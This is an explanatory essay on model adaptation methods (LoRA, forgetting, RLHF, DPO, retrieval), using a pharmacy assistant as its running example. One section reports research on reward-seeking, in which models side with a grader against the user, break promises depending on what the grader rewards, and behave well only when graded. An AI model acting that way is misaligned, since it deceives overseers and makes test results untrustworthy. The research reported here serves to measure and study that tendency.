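*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trained parameters much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to each weight matrix from fixed directions and fixed random matrices, and trains only a few coefficients, which many layers can share. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

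So few numbers can hardly contain a method for doing arithmetic, which suggests that the training mostly brought out skills the model already had. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. The smallest adapters are also less effective on harder material. A Qwen model specialised in maths averaged 55.0% over six benchmarks with about 100,000 trained numbers and 59.5% with full fine-tuning, although the second score comes from another group's run.

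Raising the rank of a LoRA adapter can make accuracy collapse. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B on hard maths problems by reinforcement learning. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% from rank 1 to rank 32, then fell to 73% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning scored 77% on the same run and averaged 73% over three runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so low-rank LoRA did at least as well. Thinking Machines had seen no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The difference is most likely due to the training recipe, which Kazakov and Javat kept the same for every rank, while Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate for each setting.

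Kazakov and Javat also found that two more elaborate adapters, DoRA and QuanTA, avoided the collapse. Researchers have proposed dozens of such variants and often report large gains over plain LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 of these studies and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants on supervised tasks, the best scores were all within one or two percentage points of each other. A variant may be less sensitive to poorly chosen training settings, but an engineer who can try several learning rates has little reason to use anything other than plain LoRA for supervised work.

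Work from 2026 has settled part of the dispute by showing that a well-tuned low-rank adapter is about as good as full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning on maths. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model on its own reflections about failed attempts, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a maths competition. There is less evidence outside maths. In Kazakov and Javat's one run on logic puzzles, LoRA scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%. The newer work does not overturn the finding that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning on billions of tokens of new text.

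### What training makes a model forget

A model trained on something new usually gets worse at other things. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. It happens because the loss measures error only on the new examples, so training doesn't penalise a step that improves the model's incident reports but worsens its answers about opening hours.

LoRA often reduces forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured this with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on these tests and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After training on maths, there was almost no difference. LoRA forgets less partly because it also learns less, which changes the model less.

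Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) ruled out that explanation in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by comparing models that had reached equal accuracy on the new task. On six text-classification tasks, LoRA still forgot less. They also found that the two methods change the weights differently. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, each of which takes the part of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs it along a direction u. After full fine-tuning, the terms with the largest σ almost always resemble terms in the original matrix, but after LoRA some of them resemble none of the original terms. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions".

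The intruders appear to cause forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, shrinking the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and reduced forgetting by a third. Shrinking old terms of similar size made the forgetting worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when they trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, because every task added its own intruders. An engineer with several requests to meet should therefore keep the adapters separate.

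A more direct remedy is to put the old behaviour back into the loss. This is called replay:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on old material

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested several versions. The "old material" can be original training text, but few developers publish theirs. The model can generate a substitute instead. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, given only the marker that opens a text, produces passages much like web pages and scientific abstracts. Marek and colleagues trained this model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising the KL divergence between its old and new predictions on the generated passages. It learned Verilog and lost almost nothing on three tests of general knowledge.

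The form of the penalty mattered. Training the model instead to predict text from another developer's corpus made forgetting worse than it was with no replay, perhaps because the model then had a second new kind of text to learn. Developers of larger models also use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super with a mixture of that model's published post-training data and examples the unmodified model had generated.

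A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it slows training. When Marek and colleagues halved the rate, learning the same amount took roughly twice as many steps. Replay let them use a high rate without the usual forgetting.

No remedy can add capacity to a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. When trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same model could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. By this measure, the pharmacy's model, trained on about 4,400 tokens per parameter, is closer to full than is ideal. But larger models forgot less in these experiments, and learning a report format takes very little capacity.

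When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used the same low learning rate for both methods, which probably explains why LoRA learned less but doesn't obviously explain the extra forgetting. Using LoRA therefore doesn't remove the need to test whether a model has kept its old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that adding a penalty to LoRA training recovered about 4 percentage points of lost performance.

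*RL's Razor* (2025) proposes using the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task to predict forgetting without testing everything. In its experiments, this measure alone accounted for forgetting under both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models and datasets. Tests are therefore still needed when the divergence is small, and a large divergence is a reason to run more of them.

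### What the owner can promise

Unloading a separate adapter restores the base model exactly. With QLoRA, it restores the 4-bit version, which already differs slightly from the original.

Once an adapter has been merged into W, subtracting it may not restore the original weights exactly, because of rounding. Suppose a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. In the common bfloat16 format, the nearest available number to 1.003 is 1, so the merge leaves this weight unchanged. If the engineer later subtracts 0.003, the result, 0.997, rounds to about 0.996. Only a saved copy of the old weights can restore them exactly.

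None of this covers how the model behaves with the adapter loaded, and no useful theorem does so for adapters of ordinary size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides a partial exception for extremely small adapters. It uses TinyLoRA to derive mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems.

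The simplest version of the argument counts possibilities. An adapter that takes k bits to store can be only one of 2ᵏ adapters, and it is unlikely that any of them looks much better than it is on a large random sample. With n training problems, the following holds with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For 13 numbers of 16 bits each, k is 208. With 7,500 training problems, the added term is 0.10, so a model that solves 91% of them should solve at least 81% of new ones from the same source. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 700 million bits. With a few hundred training examples, the added term is in the hundreds, and the bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even the 13-number bound assumes that new problems come from the same source as the old ones, and it covers only the trained task, so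 it can't rule out damage on other tasks.

### The new report format

Full fine-tuning and a separate adapter have the same goals and use the same data, but their profiles differ in most other respects:

| Yardstick | Full fine-tuning | Separate LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Overwrites existing weights | Adds parameters beside frozen weights |
| Goal | Anything that examples can show | The same, if the adapter has enough room |
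| Data | Example answers or plain text | The same, but a poor fit for billions of tokens |
| Persistence | Permanent in the weights | Until someone replaces the file |
| Scope | The whole model | An added module |
| Cost for 8 billion parameters | 6N operations per token, 128 GB | About 4N operations per token, 17 GB |
| Guarantee | Test scores, and a way back if someone kept a copy | Test scores, and exact removal |

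For the pharmacy's report format, the adapter is the better choice. Of the 300 finished reports, the engineer might use 200 for training, 40 for choosing a learning rate and 60 for the final test. The last two groups should not overlap, because using the same data to pick the best version of a model and to score it inflates the score. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, early studies that found LoRA equal to full fine-tuning often did this.

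A rank-16 adapter for Qwen3 8B has ample room for the 200 reports. The reports contain about 200,000 tokens, so by the rough estimate they hold at most 200,000 bits. The adapter has 43.6 million parameters, by Kazakov and Javat's count, and can store about 87 million bits. Its file is 87 MB, compared with 16 GB for a second copy of the model.

Because adapter files are small, one server can keep many in memory and apply a different one to each request, as Thinking Machines notes. As a further safeguard, the pharmacy can use the report adapter only when someone is writing an incident report and send every other question to the unchanged model, so the training can't harm answers about doses and opening hours. Incident reports also mention doses, so the test should check the numbers as well as the layout. If all 60 test reports are correct, the error rate on similar reports is below 5% with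 95% confidence.

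## The case for training on judgements: alignment

Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant how much of a painkiller a 78-year-old can take, and it gives only the usual maximum. Any other pharmacist can see that this answer is careless, because a 78-year-old may have weak kidneys, which clear many drugs slowly. Writing the ideal answer is harder. It should ask about kidney function unless the question includes a test result, and it shouldn't hide the dose among five warnings. Two pharmacists would word it differently, but both would prefer either version to the assistant's.

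Alignment is useful because people can often judge an answer they couldn't write or wouldn't have time to write. A judgement also contains information that an example lacks. A comparison between two answers can show the model that giving the dose at once is a mistake, whereas three hundred good answers only show it what to do.

Alignment is a goal rather than a method like fine-tuning. Training for it also updates the weights or an adapter, but the data are mostly judgements instead of example answers, and the objective favours answers that people or programs rate highly, whatever their wording.

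### From judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, so that the model gives answers worth comparing. The model then writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer.

The next step turns these preferences into a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. The usual assumption is that the chance of people preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

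probability of preferring a = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring response has an 88% probability. The loss is −ln of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people made.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training increases the average score. Write π₀ for the model at the start of this stage and π for the model in training. The objective to maximise is:

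average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here KL(π, π₀) is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the old model. Without this penalty, training can push the model towards strange text that the reward model scores highly but that no person has judged.

One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. In its simplest version, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get an "advantage". If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the others. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

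### Preference pairs without a reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an engineer can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which *Retaining by Doing* also uses:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

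r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 200 tokens. But people compare answers to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for preferences, with the model in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l:

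loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x) / π₀(l|x))])

Suppose w asks about kidney function, l gives the dose at once, and β is 0.1. The table shows the natural logarithm of each answer's probability before training and after each of two possible training runs. The margin is the number inside σ.

| | ln π(w) | ln π(l) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −36 | 0 | 0.69 |
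| After run A | −38 | −41 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| After run B | −47 | −50 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

Before training, the model is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely to write the careless answer as the careful one. After run A, the careful answer is about 20 times as likely as the careless one. Run A raises ln π(w) by 4 and lowers ln π(l) by 5, so the margin is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

Run B has the same loss, but the careful answer is about 150 times less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. An engineer using DPO should therefore watch the probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on those answers helps keep their probability from falling.

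DPO is simpler to run than RLHF because the model doesn't have to write answers during training. With an adapter, DPO doesn't need a second copy of the model, since switching the adapter off gives π₀. But the file of pairs is fixed, so it soon stops resembling what the model writes as the model changes.

### Principles and automatic checkers

A model can make the judgements instead of people. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which gives a model a list of written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using one of these principles, and is then fine-tuned on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model.

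For the pharmacy, one principle might be "Ask about kidney function before giving a dose, unless the question already covers it." Anyone can read the principle and object to it, which is harder with 2,000 separate choices. The pharmacy can also change the wording and produce new judgements overnight. However, the judging model might misapply the principle in the same way every time, whereas several pharmacists are less likely to all make the same mistake.

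When a program can check a model's answers, the model can be trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists this as one of three main post-training methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences. It is used mainly to train reasoning, because a program can easily compare a maths answer with the correct one or run tests on code.

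DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the company DeepSeek, learned to reason without supervised fine-tuning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), training rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model began to reconsider its steps and try other approaches. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, which is unsurprising because the reward covered only correctness and layout. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

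A program could check that the pharmacy assistant never exceeds the maximum dose and that the word "kidney" comes before the first number, but it couldn't easily judge whether asking about kidneys was worthwhile. A model trained only on these checks might ask about them even when someone just wants to know the opening hours.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model that learns from its own answers also tends to keep more of its old abilities. *RL's Razor* compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed under reinforcement learning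 but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

*Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern in larger models. Its supervised runs trained on correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its reinforcement learning runs used GRPO. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

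| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning: gain, drop | Reinforcement learning: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
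| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so the penalty is probably not the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* tested this with two methods that trained on the model's own answers and two that used a fixed set. In each pair, one method learned from wrong answers and the other didn't. Both methods that used the model's own answers forgot little. Both that used fixed answers forgot more, including one that compares good and bad answers much as DPO does. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, and DPO on previously collected pairs probably doesn't have it.

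Suppose, for example, that the base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards A and B equally can keep their 3:1 ratio and end at 75% A and 25% B. Fine-tuning on examples of B pushes the model towards 100% B. The KL divergence from the base model, averaged over the new model's answers, is 0.92 for the 75/25 split and 2.30 at 100% B.

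*RL's Razor* proves a general version. For right-or-wrong rewards and under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct model with the smallest such divergence. This differs slightly from the experiments, where the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence averaged over the old model's answers. In a toy task with images of digits, the two versions explained 93% and 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the version averaged over the old model's answers explained 71%.

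If the target matters more than the algorithm, supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen answers should also cause little forgetting. In the toy task, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the base model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate these labels for a language model, but *Retaining by Doing* found a workable substitute. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model writes new answers, and the engineer fine-tunes it on the correct ones. This caused mild forgetting or none. Fine-tuning on answers written only once, by the original model, still caused severe forgetting.

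A model can practise old tasks in the same way. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the latest version of the model answers some old prompts, and the answers that score well go into the next round of fine-tuning. Training on low-scoring answers worked less well than replaying the original examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains the value of replay with a toy model that has one old and one new behaviour. At the optimum, the old behaviour's share falls to zero if the model is fine-tuned only on the new one, but is exactly 10% if 10% of the training data is old.

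Several results from 2026 complicate the case for training on judgements. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Fine-tuning on the same answers made a Gemma model forget much more broadly, presumably because they were less like its own output. This fits the idea that distance from the base model matters.

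In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict *RL's Razor*. Their reinforcement-learning model diverged further from the base model than their fine-tuned model did, but forgot less. It also kept 68% of the attention heads that had mattered for the task in the base model, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model. However, they measured divergence on the old tasks, while *RL's Razor* measures it on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, so the comparison shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning rather than using it instead.

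Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget things it learned earlier in the same run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, used supervised fine-tuning to train models on the successful answers from such runs, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model trained on programming in the original order, final accuracy on each problem was on average 12.4 points below the best level reached, compared with 4.3 points after shuffling. The model solved 71.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77.6% after shuffling.

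Forgetting probably occurs because problems drop out of training once the model always solves them. All its answers to such a problem get the same reward, so training no longer reinforces the skill. Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced forgetting in all six cases.

### What judgements cost

Leading developers once used very little computation after pre-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 processor-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million in total, or about 0.2%, though this excludes training the separate reasoning model whose skills DeepSeek-V3 copied. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using more than 10% as much computation for post-training as for pre-training.

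Some coding models have used far more computation for post-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more computation than pre-training the base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in 2026, on an open model, and 85% of the total computation went into Cursor's reinforcement learning and additional training, including further pre-training on code. These are specialised products trained with rewards that programs can check, so they don't show that teaching good manners or caution takes a lot of computation.

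Counting operations also understates the processor time that reinforcement learning needs, because writing answers one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20% of a processor's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends reporting separate figures for the computation used in writing answers, updating weights and scoring. A single total can hide very different choices, since a larger model produces fewer answers or updates with the same amount of computation.

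Computing would cost the pharmacy about $2. Suppose its model writes eight 500-token answers to each of 2,000 questions, or 8 million tokens in total. Training takes about 10N operations per token, plus 2N for a reward model of the same size, which comes to 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is about an hour on one processor if reinforcement learning runs at half the speed assumed for ordinary training. The price of $2 per processor-hour is the one assumed in the DeepSeek-V3 report.

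The pharmacists' time is far more expensive. If comparing two answers takes three minutes, 2,000 comparisons take 100 hours and cost $6,000 at $60 an hour. A judging model could do the same work for a few cents. A sensible compromise is to let the model judge most pairs and have pharmacists check a random sample, along with the pairs where a wrong dose would do the most harm.

### What a good score can hide

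Test results are the only evidence that alignment has improved a model's behaviour. The formula for π* is a theorem, but it describes an optimum that training only approaches, and the reward may be wrong. Even at the optimum, the model can still give any answer that the base model could give, because exp(r/β) is never zero. With β at 0.1, lowering an answer's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, but still possible.

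The same exponential magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates long, confident answers by 0.5, they become about 150 times more likely, relative to other answers, than they should be. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and so do the choices it is learned from. A tired pharmacist, for example, may prefer a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

A more worrying possibility is that training teaches the model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one example, the user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers.

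Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all assume a chosen fact is true. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned from its documents that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was:

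grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the copies use comprehensions 80% and 20% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores the grader and follows the user would have a negative gap. Greater familiarity with comprehensions doesn't by itself create a gap, because both sets of documents discuss them equally.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on how the documents described the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool it needed for its task.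 Whether it kept the promise varied with whether the grader supposedly rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the measure, but the unmodified model also scored well above zero, so comparisons between versions are more informative than a single score.

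The o3 experiment studied a training run focused on capabilities, so it doesn't show that training on a few thousand pharmacists' judgements would have the same effect. But it does make test scores weaker evidence of good behaviour. A model that behaves well because it detects a grader can pass the same test as one that behaves well everywhere, and the two may behave differently when nobody is grading. Training against the bad behaviour may not help, because it can teach the model more about what graders reward.

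### The careless answers

The two main ways of training on judgements have similar profiles:

| Yardstick | DPO on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Updates weights or an adapter | The same |
| Goal | Better behaviour | Better behaviour, or better reasoning where a program can check it |
| Data | A file of judged pairs | Prompts, and a reward model or checker |
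| Persistence | Permanent, or until someone replaces the adapter | The same |
| Scope | The whole model or an added module | The same |
| Cost | About 8N operations per token, plus the judgements | About 10N per generated token, plus scoring and any judgements |
| Guarantee | Test scores, and exact removal of a separate adapter | The same |

If the pharmacists' only complaint were the missing question about kidneys, the engineer should first try adding one sentence to the system prompt. Alignment training makes sense if the pharmacists use "careless" to mean many faults that they recognise but can't reduce to a short list.

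DPO with an adapter is a reasonable start. Each pair needs at least one careful answer, which the assistant may seldom write now. The engineer could get some by giving it the kidney instruction while it writes half of the answers, then leaving the instruction out during training. The training set should also include many questions that don't require a check on kidney function, or the assistant may learn to ask about it every time. After each round, the new model should write fresh pairs for the pharmacists to judge, so that the training data stay close to its own answers.

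For the final test, pharmacists who didn't judge the training pairs could review answers to 300 new questions, worded like real ones from the counter, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They should count the needless questions the assistant asks as well as the necessary ones it misses, and check the doses themselves. The engineer should also test the assistant's stated confidence, because alignment can make it less accurate. Later fine-tuning can undo some of the improvement, so the engineer should repeat the whole test after any such change.

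## The case for leaving the weights alone: retrieval augmentation

When the national guideline lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, a pharmacy can replace one page in a folder. The page has a date and a publisher, and any pharmacist can read it. A model that stores the old dose in its weights has no single page to replace, because the dose depends on many numbers that also help to produce other answers, and nobody can look up where it came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists expensive updates and hard-to-trace sources as the main drawbacks of storing knowledge in weights.

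Retrieval augmentation keeps the facts in documents and gives the model the relevant passages with each question. Engineers usually call this RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, the name Patrick Lewis and colleagues gave in 2020 to a system that looked up passages in Wikipedia. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it is now the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents outside the training data.

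Dates and citations matter in medicine. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how outdated knowledge can cause harm in cancer care. A model may recommend a superseded treatment and support it with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A pharmacist who sees the date and source of a retrieved passage can catch the mistake.

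### From question to answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical system in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. The system first splits each article into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring chunks share 300 tokens, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. A 7,000-token guideline would become ten chunks.

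A small separate model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts on similar subjects. The software scales each embedding to unit length and stores it in an index built for fast searching. This happens before anyone asks a question.

When a question arrives, the same small model embeds it as a list of numbers. The system scores each chunk by multiplying the numbers in the same positions in the two lists and adding the results. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a chunk at (1, 0). The system takes the 20 chunks with the highest scores.

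Next, another model, called a reranker, takes the question together with each of the 20 chunks and gives each pair a new score. This is slower than comparing embeddings but more discriminating, because a chunk's embedding is computed without the question. The reranker can, for example, give a low score to a chunk that lists the dose for children when the question is about an adult. The software puts the four highest-scoring chunks in front of the question, along with an instruction to use only the supplied text, and the model answers as usual.

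Some systems search by words instead of embeddings. BM25, the standard method, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This works well for drug names, since two painkillers with similar uses may have similar embeddings but different names. BM25 handles misspellings badly, which is why many systems combine the two kinds of search.

The inserted chunks and the pharmacist's question affect only a single request. Afdideh and colleagues call a maintained system prompt and a maintained document store "version-persistent", because each lasts until someone issues a new version. The system prompt goes into every request, while a page in the store affects a request only when the search finds it.

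### What the extra reading costs

If the pharmacy's system adds four chunks of 750 tokens to each question, the 8-billion-parameter model needs 4.8 × 10¹³ operations to read those 3,000 extra tokens. Beyond 10,000 questions, the extra reading takes more computation in total than a single training run on 10 million tokens.

Running a large reranker can cost far more than having the assistant read the chunks it selects. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a reranker with 8 billion parameters to choose among 128 chunks. With chunks of 750 tokens, that reranker would process 96,000 tokens per question, 32 times as many as the assistant reads. After about 300 questions, the pharmacy would have spent more than the training run cost. Using a small reranker on 20 candidate chunks avoids most of this expense.

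Caching can reduce the computation needed to read text. The software saves the intermediate numbers that the attention mechanism uses and reuses them when another input begins with the same text. If every request starts with the same 3,000-token guideline, the model processes it once. After that, each new token takes about 5% more computation than it would without the guideline, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula. But the saved numbers for a passage depend on everything that precedes it, so the software can't reuse them exactly after different text. Caching therefore helps much more with a fixed system prompt than with search results that change with every question.

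The cache also takes memory. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, measured more than 12 GB for a 128,000-token text, using a model with only 2 billion parameters. That is about 0.1 MB per token.

Comparing retrieval with a single training run also makes training look better than it is, because a model seldom learns the documents' contents in one pass.

### Retrieval against training for new facts

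*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions, written with GPT-4's help, about American events too recent to be in their training data. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% correctly on its own and 87.5% with retrieval. Further training on the relevant Wikipedia articles raised its score without retrieval only to 50.4%, or to 58.8% when the training text included ten paraphrases of each passage. Adding retrieval to the model trained on paraphrases gave 83.0%, which was lower than the original model's score with retrieval.

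Training does so poorly partly because a model tends to learn a fact only in the direction the text states it. In one run of *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a small GPT-3 model learned to name fictional people from their descriptions with 99.9% accuracy, but scored zero when given a name and asked for the description. When the statement was in the prompt, almost every GPT-3 model reversed it perfectly.

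Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this more systematically with Gemini 1.5 Flash. On the same kind of fictional biographies, the model scored near zero on reversals after fine-tuning and near perfect with the whole dataset in its input. They then built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words so that pre-training couldn't help. Putting the text in the input still worked better than training on it, but by a smaller margin, and the model did poorly with either method on categories that had only one stated fact.

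Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to close most of the gap. A model reads the documents and writes out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which the engineer adds to the training data. On several tests this did better than putting the documents in the input. So the weights can hold the facts in a usable form, but working out the consequences before training takes extra computation.

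Other researchers have used generated text on a much larger scale. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) had a model pick out the people, places and things in a collection of stories and articles and write new texts about how they relate. Training Llama 3 8B on these texts raised its score on questions about the collection from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the gain retrieval gave. Han and colleagues outperformed retrieval by training on equal parts of generated documents and generated questions with explained answers. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote most of the material. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on QuALITY (fiction), LongHealth (patient records) and FinanceBench (company reports).

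| Test | Model | Retrieval | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Training beats retrieval in five of the six rows, but mostly by small margins. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so a difference of three or four points could easily be chance. The training also included practice at answering questions, which the models using retrieval did not get. That practice helps by itself, since training on generated questions about LongHealth improved scores on QuALITY, an unrelated collection. The advantage of combining training with retrieval is more convincing, because it appears in every row and reaches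 10 points on LongHealth with Llama.

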